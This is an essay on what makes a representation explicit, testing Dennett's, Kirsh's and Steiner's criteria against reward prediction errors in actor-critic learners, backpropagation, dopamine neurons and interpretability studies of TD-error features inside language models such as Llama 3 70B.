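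Hadley's other, more damaging objection is that the constant-time criterion is much too strict, because it excludes virtually all sentences of natural language from explicit representation. It might exclude them because people take in a sentence word by word and have to work out how the words fit together, which generally takes longer for longer sentences. It would be odd if a theory that began from the explicitness of written language implied that "The cat is asleep" doesn't explicitly say that the cat is asleep.

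Kirsh could reply that a sentence has to fit within the reader's attention span, which limits its length and therefore how long it takes to read. But the same kind of limit makes chess a constant-time problem, so this reply works only if Kirsh can say independently how low the limit must be.

Kirsh has a better reply if he gives up the cutoff. "The cat is asleep" is then very explicit for a fluent reader, though perhaps not quite as explicit as a single familiar word. Kirsh pointed out that some sentences are much harder. "Police police police police police" is grammatical and means that police who are supervised by other police also supervise police. Most people struggle to extract its meaning even though they know all the words, so it is reasonable to call it less explicit for them than "The cat is asleep".

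This answers the objection but leaves us without a yes-or-no definition. Hadley offered definitions meant to preserve most of our firm judgements about straightforward cases and to keep the debate between classicists and connectionists about explicit beliefs and rules meaningful. A debate about how explicit a belief is could also be meaningful, but people would have to say what degree they were arguing about.

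### Steiner's objections and his alternative

Steiner objects to Kirsh, Clark and Clapin together, although his objections don't apply equally to all three. His main complaint is that they confuse the presence of information with access to it, and he thinks their theory is really about access. Whether a vehicle carries some content depends on the vehicle, while how easily a system can use that content depends largely on the system's abilities.

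Kirsh would presumably accept part of this description, since he thinks explicitness is mainly a matter of access. He could add that Dennett's definition also mentions a reader. But Steiner is right that whether a vehicle is there and how much work it takes to use it are separate questions, and a single measure of work can fail to distinguish them. Information might be hard to get because the system has no vehicle for it yet, or because the vehicle is in a place that takes a long time to search.

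Steiner also objects that the theory excludes information inside isolated modules, which are specialised parts of the mind whose internal workings the rest of the mind can't access. Our visual system, for instance, estimates depth partly from small differences between the images in the two eyes. We see the depth, but we can't report the size of the differences or use them for anything else. Steiner thinks such information can be explicit, because it is physically present in a distinct form and has effects.

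This is a serious problem for anyone who requires explicit information to have many uses. It is much less serious for Kirsh, who can say that the information is explicit for the process that calculates depth but not for the parts of the mind that plan or speak. Clark can say something similar about ease of use, although the information would still score low on variety of uses.

Steiner's remaining objection is that information can be accessible at a certain time without being accessed at that time. Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia are not thinking about it now, but they could easily recall it if someone asked. If easy access is enough to make information explicit, then this information is explicit both before and after the question. Steiner holds instead that explicitness depends on what is actually occurring.

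One could answer that "explicit" and "active" are different terms and that we need both. Dennett's definition also allows a sentence in a computer's memory to be explicit while the computer is doing something else, but at least that sentence is physically there. The objection is stronger against Clark and Clapin, because on their view information can be explicit when neither an active state nor a separate stored item carries it. To explain something that happens at a particular moment, we can't rely on a criterion that is satisfied just as well before it happens.

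Steiner's own definition again ties explicitness to a particular time. A content p is explicitly represented in a system S at a time t if and only if there is a distinct physical structure whose occurrence has the function of carrying p in S at t. Unlike Fodor, Steiner doesn't require a symbol with its own internal syntax. The structure doesn't need sharp boundaries in space either. Two groups of neurons might carry different contents while sharing some neurons. Steiner rules out complete overlap, in which two contents have exactly the same active parts as their vehicle, because we could then no longer assign a single content to that vehicle. For the same reason, the two answers in the small network are not explicit while they are only in its weights.

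The definition handles modules and the difference between stored and active information well, but it has two problems. Steiner says that we pick out a vehicle among all the firing neurons by the content we attribute to it. If so, whether a distinct structure is present depends partly on our interpretation, a dependence one might have hoped to avoid by defining explicitness through physical presence. The definition also ignores how hard the content is to use. A stored message that a system can decode in a second and one that takes it a year could both count as explicit.

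Martínez and Ezquerro take an intermediate position, proposing three conditions that keep a structural requirement but treat explicitness as a matter of degree. They support these conditions with psychological research on learning and development. This general approach seems right, because a system can have a distinct vehicle for some information and still need to do a lot of work to use it.

### Where Dennett and Kirsh agree and disagree

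There are two kinds of clear disagreement between how easy information is to use and whether it has a token. Information can be one easy step away without having a token yet, or it can have a token that takes a great deal of work to find or understand. The table uses Kirsh's measure of computation, not his constant-time cutoff.

| Information and reader | Dennett | Kirsh | Do they agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
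| The number 27, for a calculator that is about to add 15 to it | Explicit: the calculator holds a token and can use it | Explicit: the next operation uses it directly | Yes |
| The rules of addition, for a calculator whose circuits conform to them | Tacit | Not explicit: the calculator has no way to extract the rules | Yes, that it isn't explicit |
| Whether White can force a win, for a computer that stores the rules of chess | Implicit, but not potentially explicit | Not explicit in practice: the search is too long | Yes, that it isn't explicit |
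| That Eeyore has ears, for someone who knows the premises but hasn't drawn the conclusion | Implicit and potentially explicit | Almost explicit: one easy step is enough | No |
| A sentence in an unsorted archive of a million, for a clerk who has to search from the beginning | Explicit: the sentence is there and the clerk can read it | Far from explicit: the clerk has to check about 500,000 sentences on average | No |
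| The meaning of "Police police police police police", for a fluent reader | Explicit: the sentence is there and the reader can eventually parse it | Much less explicit than the meaning of an ordinary sentence | No |

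## Errors held in a dedicated variable

If a program stores an error in a dedicated variable, the error is explicit by both Dennett's definition and Kirsh's measure. By both, information is explicit only for a reader, and in many learning systems the part that reads the error is not the part that chooses what to do.

### One step of an actor-critic learner

An actor-critic learner has a critic, which predicts the value of each state, and an actor, which chooses the actions. Either can be a table or a neural network. Suppose that in state s the agent can go left or right. The actor has a preference score for each direction and converts the scores into probabilities. Both scores start at 0, so each direction has a probability of 0.5. With the numbers from the earlier example, one step goes like this:

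1. The actor receives s as its input and draws an action at random, using its two probabilities. It goes right.
2. The environment returns a reward of 0.2 and the new state s'.
3. The critic predicts 0.4 for s and 0.5 for s', so the program calculates δ = 0.25, as before, and stores it.
4. The critic's update rule reads δ, multiplies it by 0.1 and raises V(s) from 0.4 to 0.425.
5. The actor's update rule reads the same δ. With a learning rate of 1, it adds 0.25 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.125 to the score for right and subtracts 0.125 from the score for left. The next time the agent is in s, it will go right with a probability of about 0.56.
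6. On the next step, the program calculates a new δ and writes it over the 0.25.

The error comes after the action, so it can't have influenced the choice it evaluates. *Real-Time Recurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes how the error both measures the accuracy of the critic's prediction and reinforces or discourages what the actor did.

The stored δ meets Dennett's definition. The physical object is a pattern of charge in the computer's memory, its content is that the last step went 0.25 better than predicted, and the two update rules can read and use it. It meets Kirsh's conditions too. The variable has its own address, which keeps it distinct from its neighbours in memory. The number has a fixed length, often 32 bits, so reading it takes the same time whatever its value is. Each update rule can multiply by it directly. A network with a million weights needs about a million of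 these multiplications, but they are part of using δ rather than extracting it.

δ makes only limited information explicit, though. The number 0.25 alone doesn't show whether the reward was higher than expected or the new state was more promising. A reward of 0.65 followed by a state with zero value would have produced the same δ.

δ also doesn't indicate which earlier steps deserve credit. *Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed et al., 2024) describes learners that keep a separate record for this, called an eligibility trace. For each weight, the trace measures how much that weight has contributed to recent predictions, and it fades at every step. The program multiplies δ by the trace to get the update, so one error can correct many predictions. Suppose the critic is a table and the trace fades to 0.72 of its value per step. The state that the agent visited just before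 s then has a trace of 0.72, so its predicted value rises by 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.72 = 0.018.

Overwriting δ doesn't always remove every record of it. Elsayed and colleagues designed an optimizer (the part of a program that applies the updates) that keeps a running maximum of the size of recent update signals for each weight, to scale down unusually large ones. If δ = 0.25 sets a new maximum for a weight with a trace of 1, and the maximum decays by a tenth per step, the optimizer will hold 0.225 one step later and about 0.2 the step after that, unless a larger signal arrives. The maximum records only size, so a few steps later the program still has evidence that something unexpected happened, but not of whether it was good or bad.

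### Stored experience and recalculated errors

Most deep reinforcement learning programs store their experience in a replay buffer and learn from a step only when they later draw it from the buffer (Elelimy and White, 2026, *On Adaptive Step Sizes for Eligibility Traces in Deep Reinforcement Learning*). A typical entry contains a state, an action, a reward and the next state, but not the error δ, which the program calculates when it draws the entry.

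The recalculated error can differ from the original. If V(s) has since risen to 0.5 and V(s') is still 0.5, the same step now yields δ = 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15. An entry may stay in a large buffer for a million steps, but each error the program calculates from it lasts for only one update. The buffer therefore keeps a lasting record of the event but not of the error, whose size depends on which prediction we compare the event with.

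Buffers also dilute the effect of any one error, because the program averages over many. When Elsayed and colleagues cut the buffers of three standard algorithms to a single step, the algorithms performed close to random across 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks, even after extensive tuning. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) explains that one noisy TD error can cause an update large enough to make the agent's behaviour collapse. Elsayed and colleagues made learning without a buffer work by adding methods to prevent this, including rescaling the error and limiting the size of updates.

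### Backpropagation's error values

When the critic is a neural network, the program must calculate how much to change each weight, and the standard method is backpropagation. The network processes its input from the first layer to the last, and the program keeps the activations. The program then compares the output with the target and works backwards, using the weights to calculate an error value for each unit in the previous layer. Suppose an input unit with an activation of 1 connects to a hidden unit by a weight of 0.5, and the hidden unit connects to the output by a weight of 0.8. The hidden activation is 0.5 and the output is 0.4. If the target is 0.65, the output error is 0.25, and the hidden unit's error value is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Each weight changes by the learning rate times the error value of the unit it leads to, times the activation of the unit it comes from. With a learning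 rate of 0.1, the second weight rises by 0.1 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.0125 and the first by 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02. The new output is 0.52 × 0.8125 = 0.4225, a little closer to the target.

These error values are explicit in the same way as δ. Each has its own place in an array and is a direct input to two calculations, one for the changes to the weights leading into the unit and one for the error values of the previous layer.

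It is less clear that the hidden unit's value represents an *error*. The output missed its target of 0.65 by 0.25, but the hidden unit had no target. Its value of 0.2 indicates that a slightly higher activation there would have brought the output closer to its target, and how strong that effect would have been. It isn't a difference between what the unit predicted and what it got. A large network may calculate billions of these values in one update, and counting each one as an error would be a mistake.

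In backpropagation, a layer's error values usually disappear quickly. Once the program has used them to calculate that layer's weight changes and the previous layer's error values, they are no longer needed, and common software discards them to save memory. An error value in a 50-layer network may therefore last for only about a fiftieth of the backward pass. The first layer's activations have to last much longer because the program uses them at the very end of the pass. In a learner without a buffer, δ can stay in its variable until the next step, so it usually outlasts the error values that the program derives from it.

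### Dopamine neurons

The closest biological counterpart of δ is the firing of dopamine neurons in the midbrain. At rest, these neurons fire a few times a second. *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014), a blog post about a philosophy paper of the same name, describes the best-known recordings, which Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published in 1997. A monkey had learned that a cue, such as a flash of light, came about a second before a squirt of fruit juice. The researchers compared how the neurons fired when the juice came without the cue, when it followed the cue, and when the cue came but the juice didn't.

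The TD error accounts for all the results. In the table, the juice has a value of 1, there is no discounting, and nothing predicts the cue.

| Event | TD error | Firing |
|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives without the cue | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 | Above baseline |
| The cue appears | 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 | Above baseline |
| Juice arrives after the cue | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 | At baseline |
| No juice arrives after the cue | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 | Below baseline |

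A signal that tracked only reward would have risen every time the juice arrived and not responded to the cue. One that tracked surprise, whether good or bad, would have risen when the juice failed to come.

The error depends on the prediction as much as on the reward. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* notes that the same reward produces a positive error after a small prediction and a negative one after a large prediction. If a monkey receives 0.5 ml of juice, the error is +0.2 ml if it expected 0.3 ml and −0.2 ml if it expected 0.7 ml.

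These recordings show that the firing varies with the error, but not that anything in the brain uses the firing. Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested this in rats in 2013. The rats first learned that a sound predicted sugar water. The researchers then presented a light with the sound and gave the same sugar water. Rats normally learn little about the light, because the sound already predicts the reward and there is no error to learn from. When the researchers artificially activated the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar water arrived, the rats learned to respond to the light. On the consumer account of representation, the researchers had created a false token, because the learning mechanism changed the rats' behaviour as if the reward had been better than expected, when it was just what the rats expected.

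Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, describes the dopamine signal as global because dopamine neurons send it widely to the striatum (a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions) and the frontal cortex. He also reports error signals in other neurons that project to narrower targets. More recently, *Distributed representations of temporally accumulated reward prediction errors in the mouse cortex* looked for positive and negative errors by rewarding mice at random on half of the trials in which they moved an object to a goal. If a reward is worth 1 and the mouse expects 0.5, each success produces an error of +0.5 if it is rewarded or −0.5 if it is not.

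Dopamine neurons also respond to things other than reward prediction errors. In a 2017 experiment by Yuji Takahashi and colleagues, rats' dopamine neurons responded when the animals received a different flavour of milk from the one expected, even though they liked both equally. Dopamine bursts precede movements, and dopamine levels affect how animals perceive time. In complex environments, different dopamine neurons respond to different features, although their responses to the reward itself are more alike. One proposal is that each neuron signals the prediction error for only some features of the situation, so the brain has many partial errors instead of a single δ.

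This makes the biological error less explicit on Kirsh's measure than the number in the program. If extra dopamine could mean that the reward was better, that its flavour was different or that the animal was about to move, a synapse needs further information to distinguish these cases. Perhaps the timing or the synapse's own recent activity provides it. A program that reads δ doesn't need this information, because its designer reserved the variable for one quantity.

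### Shea on what the error is about

In the 2014 paper, the philosopher Nicholas Shea argued that reward prediction errors are metarepresentations, meaning that they represent something about the content of another representation. The blog post illustrates this with a price tag, which is itself a representation. Saying that the tag came from a dot-matrix printer concerns only its form, while saying "that's more than I was planning on spending" concerns its content. For Shea, a state is a metarepresentation if its correctness condition concerns what another representation represents.

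On his account, the error signal has two kinds of content. Its indicative content is that the predicted reward differs from the feedback by a certain amount. Its imperative content is an instruction to revise the prediction up or down in proportion to that difference. The animal doesn't need a concept of prediction or of reward for the signal to have this content.

Whether δ is correct depends on the current stored prediction, as Shea's account implies. Suppose a fault changes the stored V(s) from 0.4 to 0.8 just before the step. The number that would improve the prediction is now 0.65 − 0.8 = −0.15 instead of 0.25. The agent's past rewards are the same as before, so if δ were only about the world and meant something like "more reward than usual", its correct value would not have changed.

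In Shea's simplified model the feedback is an immediate reward, but in temporal-difference learning the target includes V(s'), which is itself a prediction. If the true value of s' is 0.2 instead of 0.5, the true value of s is 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.38, and the prediction of 0.4 was slightly too high. So δ = 0.25 is correct if it means that the prediction was 0.25 below the target, but false if it means that the prediction was below the true value. The first reading seems better for a single update, because the program has calculated the mismatch properly and the mistake is in V(s'). The second reading fits better with the purpose of learning, which is to predict rewards accurately.

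*Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* (Pain and Mann, 2024) extends Shea's argument beyond reward by applying Millikan's account to prediction errors in general. An error signal corresponds to the size of a mistake in a prediction, and its consumer improves later predictions by adjusting to it.

The imperative half of Shea's account is more doubtful. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, argues that many states which shape what a system does are mere triggers. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen, but they don't represent a command to distribute it. For Ward, a state represents something to be done only if it can help bring about an outcome through different behaviours, as circumstances require. The critic's update rule always multiplies δ and adds the result, so by Ward's standard δ looks more like a trigger than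 an instruction. Her argument concerns directive states, however, so δ could still represent how wrong the prediction was.

### Whose representation it is

In the walk-through, the actor received only the state. The update rules read δ, but they are not part of the actor network. This suggests that δ is explicit for the training procedure but not for the network it trains, because an error is explicit for a system only if the system can read it, and the actor can't read δ. Cummins's point about the interpreter and the chess program has the same form.

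We can check the second premise by changing the stored δ from 0.25 to −0.25 and leaving the weights alone. The actor's next choice has exactly the same probabilities as before, and only the update rules respond to the change. If we freeze the weights after training and delete the code that calculates δ, the actor still chooses actions in the same way. The critic network can't read δ either, since it also receives only states.

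Someone might reply that brains contain signals that only plasticity mechanisms use, meaning the mechanisms that change connections between neurons. Some of the chemical events inside a synapse may help determine whether it gets stronger without affecting the neuron's current activity. We consider these signals part of the brain rather than part of a separate trainer, and the animal as a whole learns from them. If so, the fact that only a learning mechanism uses δ doesn't show that δ lies outside the learning system.

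The reply is right about that, but it doesn't make δ available to the actor. It shows that a larger system, made up of the actor, the critic and the update rules, contains both the error and what reads it. Treating these parts as one system is more natural in some cases than in others. A company may train a network in a data centre and release only the finished weights, and the network can then be used without ever being connected to anything that could read an error. Elsayed and colleagues, in contrast, had a learner play Pong on a small microcontroller, which ran all the learning as well as the play. That is much closer to an animal, which always carries its plasticity mechanisms with it.

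In brains too, a signal that only the machinery for modifying a synapse can read is explicit for that machinery but not for the processes that plan or speak, as with the differences between the images in our two eyes. Dopamine is a poor example of such a signal because it also changes how readily neurons in the striatum respond, so it can influence current behaviour as well as learning.

Predictive processing, the theory Pain and Mann discuss, would give errors an even larger role in the brain's current activity. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and each level of processing sends its unexplained errors to the level above. Pain and Mann give the example of someone who wakes at night and sees a sinister figure in the corner. When the light goes on, the input no longer fits the prediction, and the resulting errors lead the brain to perceive a pile of clothes instead.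 The person's perception changes right away, whether or not any connection changes permanently. Errors of this kind would be explicit for the perceiving system itself. But as Pain and Mann acknowledge, it isn't settled that brains work this way.

### An agent that receives its own error

A designer could also give the actor its own δ as an extra input. After the step that went 0.25 better than predicted, the actor would receive both the new state s' and the number 0.25 before choosing its next action. The update rules would still use δ as before.

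Suppose such an agent has learned a route through a maze, and someone blocks a corridor. At the dead end, δ is −0.5. An ordinary actor can respond to that error only by changing its weights, which may take many attempts. The actor with the extra input might turn around and explore as soon as it receives a large negative δ, even with its weights frozen. In another maze it might learn to slow down instead. This would partly meet Ward's standard, because the same signal could help the agent reach its goal through different behaviours. δ would also rank higher on Clark's second dimension, the number of ways a system can use information.

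The actor must also learn to use the extra input, δ. If every weight on the connection from δ is zero, the number reaches the actor but has no effect on what it does. We can test whether the actor uses δ by freezing the weights, switching the input from 0.25 to −0.25 and checking whether the action probabilities change.

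## Errors recoverable from a network's activations

The actor-critic learner stores its error where only the training procedure can read it. A network's later layers, by contrast, compute with the activations of earlier ones, so an error present in those activations could affect what the network does next. It is less obvious what "present" means, because with enough work someone could calculate many quantities from a few thousand activations, including many that make no difference to the network.

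### Three ways of recovering δ

Suppose three units hold the reward (0.2), the predicted value of the new state (0.5) and the predicted value of the old state (0.4). No unit holds the temporal-difference error δ, but it can be calculated from the three activations. With a discount factor of 0.9, δ = 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.25.

In another network, earlier layers might have calculated δ = 0.25 and spread it over two units in the proportions 0.6 and 0.8, which gives activations of 0.15 and 0.2. A unit in the next layer can then recover δ with a weighted sum, 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.25. Researchers say such a quantity lies along a direction in the space of activations. Several quantities can share the same units. If the network also adds a second quantity, 0.5, in the proportions 0.8 and −0.6, the activations become 0.55 and −0.1. The weights 0.6 and 0.8 still yield 0.25, and the weights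 0.8 and −0.6 yield 0.5.

The activations might instead hold only a record of what happened over thirty episodes, such as the agent going left, seeing an apple, going right and getting 9 points. To recover the latest δ, a reader would first have to run a learning algorithm over the whole record to work out what the agent should have predicted by then.

| What the activations hold | Dennett | Kirsh |
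|---|---|---|
| r, V(s) and V(s') in separate units | Implicit if the network also represents γ; potentially explicit if a later layer can do the subtraction | Almost explicit: one weighted sum |
| δ along a direction | Explicit, if a pattern across units can be a token and a later layer can read it | Almost explicit: one weighted sum |
| A record of states, actions and rewards | Implicit only if the network also represents the learning rule and its settings; potentially explicit if later layers can run the rule | Far from explicit: many updates |

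Dennett and Kirsh disagree about a network that holds the values needed to calculate δ in separate units but has not calculated δ itself. On Kirsh's measure, this network is equivalent to one that has calculated δ, because a unit in the next layer needs one weighted sum in either case. On Dennett's definition, the two networks differ, because δ has a token only if the network has calculated it.

The three activations determine δ only for a given γ. With γ = 0.5 instead of 0.9, they would give a δ of 0.05. If 0.9 occurs in the network only as a connection weight, the network applies the discount rate without representing it, so δ doesn't follow from what the network explicitly represents.

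Two quantities encoded along different directions in the same units are consistent with Steiner's rule that two contents can't share exactly the same vehicle, if we take the vehicle to be the component along a direction rather than the units, since the network can change either quantity without changing the other.

### Other quantities that the activations imply

If a network explicitly represents r, V(s), V(s') and γ, it implicitly represents δ. It also implicitly represents −δ (−0.25), δ² (0.0625), the sum of the reward and both predictions (1.1), and infinitely many other quantities, and the network uses almost none of them. Calling an error implicit therefore means little more than that the network represents the quantities needed to compute it. If an implicit δ were enough to make a state good, the implicit −δ should also make that state bad.

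Kirsh's measure rules out some of these quantities, since they take thousands of steps to calculate. But it doesn't single out δ. Reversing the sign of each weight gives −δ with exactly the same amount of work, and adding the three activations together takes just as little.

The way the network uses δ distinguishes it from other combinations of the three activations. Suppose a later layer adds a tenth of some combination to the old prediction. If the combination is δ, the prediction moves from 0.4 to 0.425, closer to the target, and the same rule will work on other steps too. If it is the sum, the prediction moves to 0.51 and keeps rising on later steps whether or not it was too low. Use also determines how to interpret the sign. A network could store −0.25 and subtract a tenth of it, again giving 0.425. Someone who looked only at the stored number would mistake a step that went better than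 predicted for one that went worse.

### Whose reading counts

Researchers often look for a quantity by training a probe to predict it from a network's activations. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers points out that this method has a general problem because it relies on the information in the activations and not on whether the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, adds that activations can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation accesses.

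Errors are especially prone to this problem. A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum, would decode δ perfectly from the units that hold 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 by learning the weights 1, 0.9 and −1. Researchers might conclude that the network encodes its TD error, even though only their probe did the subtraction.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) distinguishes information that a probe can decode from information that later layers can exploit. It explains that researchers prefer small linear probes because a large network can learn to compute anything that such a probe can. A probe's success is therefore a good reason to think that later layers could have learned to use the information, but it doesn't show that they can use it now, so it can't establish that a quantity is explicit for the network. If all the later layers' connections from the relevant units have a weight of zero,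 those layers are in the same position as the maze agent that received δ but hadn't learned to use it.

*From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) studied how the language model Llama 3.1 70B keeps track of its own predictions. Two quantities were easy to decode from the model's activations. One was the surprise of the latest token (a word or part of a word), which is higher when the model gave that token a lower probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a surprise of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The other was entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. Pushing the activations towards the pattern for high surprise made the model's next predictions more spread out, and pushing them towards the pattern for low surprise made the predictions less spread out. But pushing the activations along the pattern for entropy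 hardly changed the entropy of the output.

The later layers use the surprise signal, while the entropy signal seems to be mostly a by-product. Surprise is never negative, so it is not quite an error in the sense used here. But Asvin G. and Lindsey also found that the spread of the next predictions depended on the difference between the surprise and what the model should have expected, which can be positive or negative.

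Interventions can also mislead. Pushing activations along the direction with weights 1, 0.9 and −1 changes the reward and both predictions, which later layers may use for other purposes. A stricter test would change the reward and predictions while keeping δ the same. If the reward rises to 0.3 and the old prediction to 0.5, δ is still 0.25, and a layer that uses only the error should make the same correction.

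### A transformer that stores its errors

In some small transformers, we can locate the error exactly. *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Blaser and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper on TD learning within a transformer's activations. Each step of the record has a column of numbers that describe the state, the discounted next state and the reward. Only the last number in a column changes. It starts as the reward, and it follows from the paper's equations that after each layer it equals the TD error for that step under the revised predictions.

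In an example record of two steps, the agent goes from s to s' with a reward of 0.2, then from s' to the end with a reward of 0.5. All predictions start at 0, and each layer corrects half of every error.

| | V(s) | V(s') | Stored number, step 1 | Stored number, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| After layer 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.25 |
| After layer 2 | 0.2625 | 0.375 | 0.275 | 0.125 |

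The number for the first step initially rises because s' is more valuable than the network had predicted. With enough layers, both errors approach 0 and the predictions approach 0.65 and 0.5.

This reverses the arrangement we started with, in which a network stores its predictions and the error follows from them. Here the network stores an error for every step, but it stores a prediction (with a minus sign) only for the state it has to evaluate. Each layer reads the errors to compute the next correction, and changing one of them partway through would change the final estimate. The errors are therefore explicit on both Dennett's definition and Kirsh's measure, and the network itself reads them, with its weights fixed.

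Wang and colleagues built this network by hand, then trained a three-layer version on 4,000 randomly generated tasks. The training objective rewarded good value estimates without specifying how to reach them, and the trained weights ended up close to the hand-built ones. They proved that a transformer could also implement a rival method, residual gradient, but training led to TD learning instead. Training didn't lead to TD learning when the tasks were too similar, for example when every task had the same transitions between states. Because these networks have simplified attention and receive their data in a convenient format, they show how a transformer can store errors but don't establish that large language models do so.

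### Sparse autoencoders

Finding an error in a large language model is much harder. In Llama 3 70B, each token has 8,192 activations after each of the 80 layers, and a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search this model for TD errors.

A sparse autoencoder is a small, separate network that researchers train on recorded activations. Its first half calculates a weighted sum of the activations for each of several thousand "features" and sets negative results to zero. Its second half approximates the original activations by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstructions and large total feature values, so the autoencoder learns to represent each set of activations with few features.

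In the small example, an ideal autoencoder would describe the activations 0.55 and −0.1 as 0.25 of the error direction plus 0.5 of the other direction. Researchers can then set the error feature to zero, rebuild the activations as 0.4 and −0.3, put these back into the network and observe how it behaves. They call this a lesion, after the practice in neuroscience of damaging part of the brain to learn what it does. Since features can't be negative, a single feature can represent a signed error only relative to a baseline, much as dopamine neurons signal errors relative to their resting firing rate.

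### Temporal-difference errors in Llama 3 70B

Demircan and colleagues gave Llama three text-based tasks. In the two-step task, Llama chose left or right and saw an apple or an orange, then chose again and received points. The first choice never earned points, so Llama had to judge it by what came later. The researchers ran this task 100 times with 30 episodes per run, and made the choices at random in the first seven episodes to vary the record. Llama did significantly better than chance and often found the best route, while a smaller version with 8 billion parameters performed at about chance.

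The researchers then fitted three models to Llama's choices. The best was Q-learning, a form of TD learning that predicts the value of each action in each state, with a misfit score of 2,729. A version that used only immediate rewards scored 2,864, and a model that repeated earlier choices scored 5,745.

The feature that best matched the Q-learning model's errors, with a correlation of 0.58, was in block 34. When the researchers set it to zero before each choice, Llama earned less and behaved less like a Q-learner. Zeroing the feature with the lowest correlation in the same block did not make Llama's choices fit Q-learning any worse. When the researchers forced the error feature to −10, features in later blocks matched the Q-learning model's values and errors less well, which suggests that those blocks normally use it.

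In the second task, Llama read the moves of an agent learning to cross a 5 × 5 grid and had to predict each next move. Each of the 50 agents received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for any other move. Llama predicted better when the text contained the true rewards than when the researchers replaced them with random ones, so it wasn't just copying sequences of moves. Its predictions got significantly worse when the researchers switched off four features, one in each of four blocks from block 40 onwards, that each had a correlation of at least 0.75 with the agent's TD error. Switching off the least correlated features in the same blocks made very little difference.

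The correlations are higher in the grid task than in the two-step task, but the grid errors were in the agent's predictions, and Llama could track them without making any errors itself. The two-step task is therefore better evidence that Llama has errors of its own.

The third task had no rewards. Llama read a random walk of 401 steps through 15 named places, arranged in three clusters, and predicted each next place. The researchers repeated this 20 times. TD learning can apply here if the learner predicts how often it will soon visit each place instead of how much reward it will get. A positive error then means more visits to a place than predicted, which is neither good nor bad. Features correlated with this learner's errors at up to 0.60, compared with 0.18 for the surprise of a model that only counted transitions. Every place had four equally likely neighbours, so the best possible accuracy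 was 25%. Llama reached 24.3%, and lesioning the best-matching feature, in block 64, reduced this to 18.9%.

Together, these lesions are fairly strong evidence that Llama contains something like an error along a direction in its activations, and that later blocks use it. Llama's weights never changed, so this learning took place entirely in its activations. The error would be explicit on Dennett's definition if a pattern across many units can be a token. It would also be very explicit on Kirsh's measure if the later blocks read the direction with a weighted sum.

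The evidence that the feature carries exactly δ is weaker. A correlation of 0.58 means that the feature and the error share only about a third of their variance, and choosing the best match out of many features tends to exaggerate a correlation. In the two-step task, the researchers compared the features with an error averaged over the last four transitions instead of the one-step δ, partly because this average fitted Llama's activations well. In the grid, features also correlated highly with an error that ignored future reward. The control lesions are a weak test, because a feature with almost no correlation may hardly be active in the task. A better control would be an equally active feature that tracks something else, such as the reward.

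The features also come from an autoencoder that the researchers trained separately for each task and block. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested how well autoencoders recover known features, using artificial activations built from 3,200 features, some much more common than others. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variance. On real language models, autoencoders whose directions were kept close to random starting values did about as well as normal ones in tests of targeted editing (0.73 and 0.72). A successful lesion therefore doesn't prove that a feature corresponds to one of the network's own variables.

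Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that autoencoders often get similar interpretability scores whether the transformer is trained or has random weights. This is less of a problem for the Llama study, which relied on correlations with independently calculated errors and on changes in behaviour rather than on how meaningful the features looked.

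### Later studies of value and error signals

The closest successor is *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, in which Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) looked for TD errors in ordinary reasoning, with no points in the prompt. They defined the value of a half-finished solution to a maths problem as the chance that the model will go on to get it right. To calculate the error signal, they estimated this value by having the model finish the solution repeatedly from the same point. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed from just before a paragraph and 8 of 10 from just after it, the TD error for that paragraph is 0.5 (without discounting).

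They report that under 1% of the units in a layer are enough to predict value, and call these "value neurons". Switching off value neurons amounting to 1% of the units in a single early layer of a 7-billion-parameter model reduced its accuracy on a set of maths problems from 75.2% to an average of 20.3%, while switching off random units left it at 74.6%. They also tested recall of facts for one of these layers, and it hardly changed. They call these results preliminary. One possible confound is that the value neurons may overlap with units that have unusually large activations, and removing those units might harm the model regardless of what information they carry.

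The researchers also found "dopamine neurons", which predict the TD error. In one example, the activation of such a neuron peaked when the model found a crucial step and dipped when it made a logical mistake. They trained the probe only on paragraphs where the error exceeded 0.3 in either direction, so the result applies to large errors. When they switched off value neurons in earlier layers, the dopamine neurons stopped predicting the error, as expected if the network calculates errors from values.

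But the study doesn't show that later layers use the dopamine neurons. Xu and colleagues read these neurons with their own search program, which had the model write four versions of each next paragraph and kept the one that the dopamine probe scored highest. Average accuracy across three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% when a version was kept at random. The study extends the Llama result to other models and a more natural kind of task, but it gives better evidence that networks use values than that they use errors.

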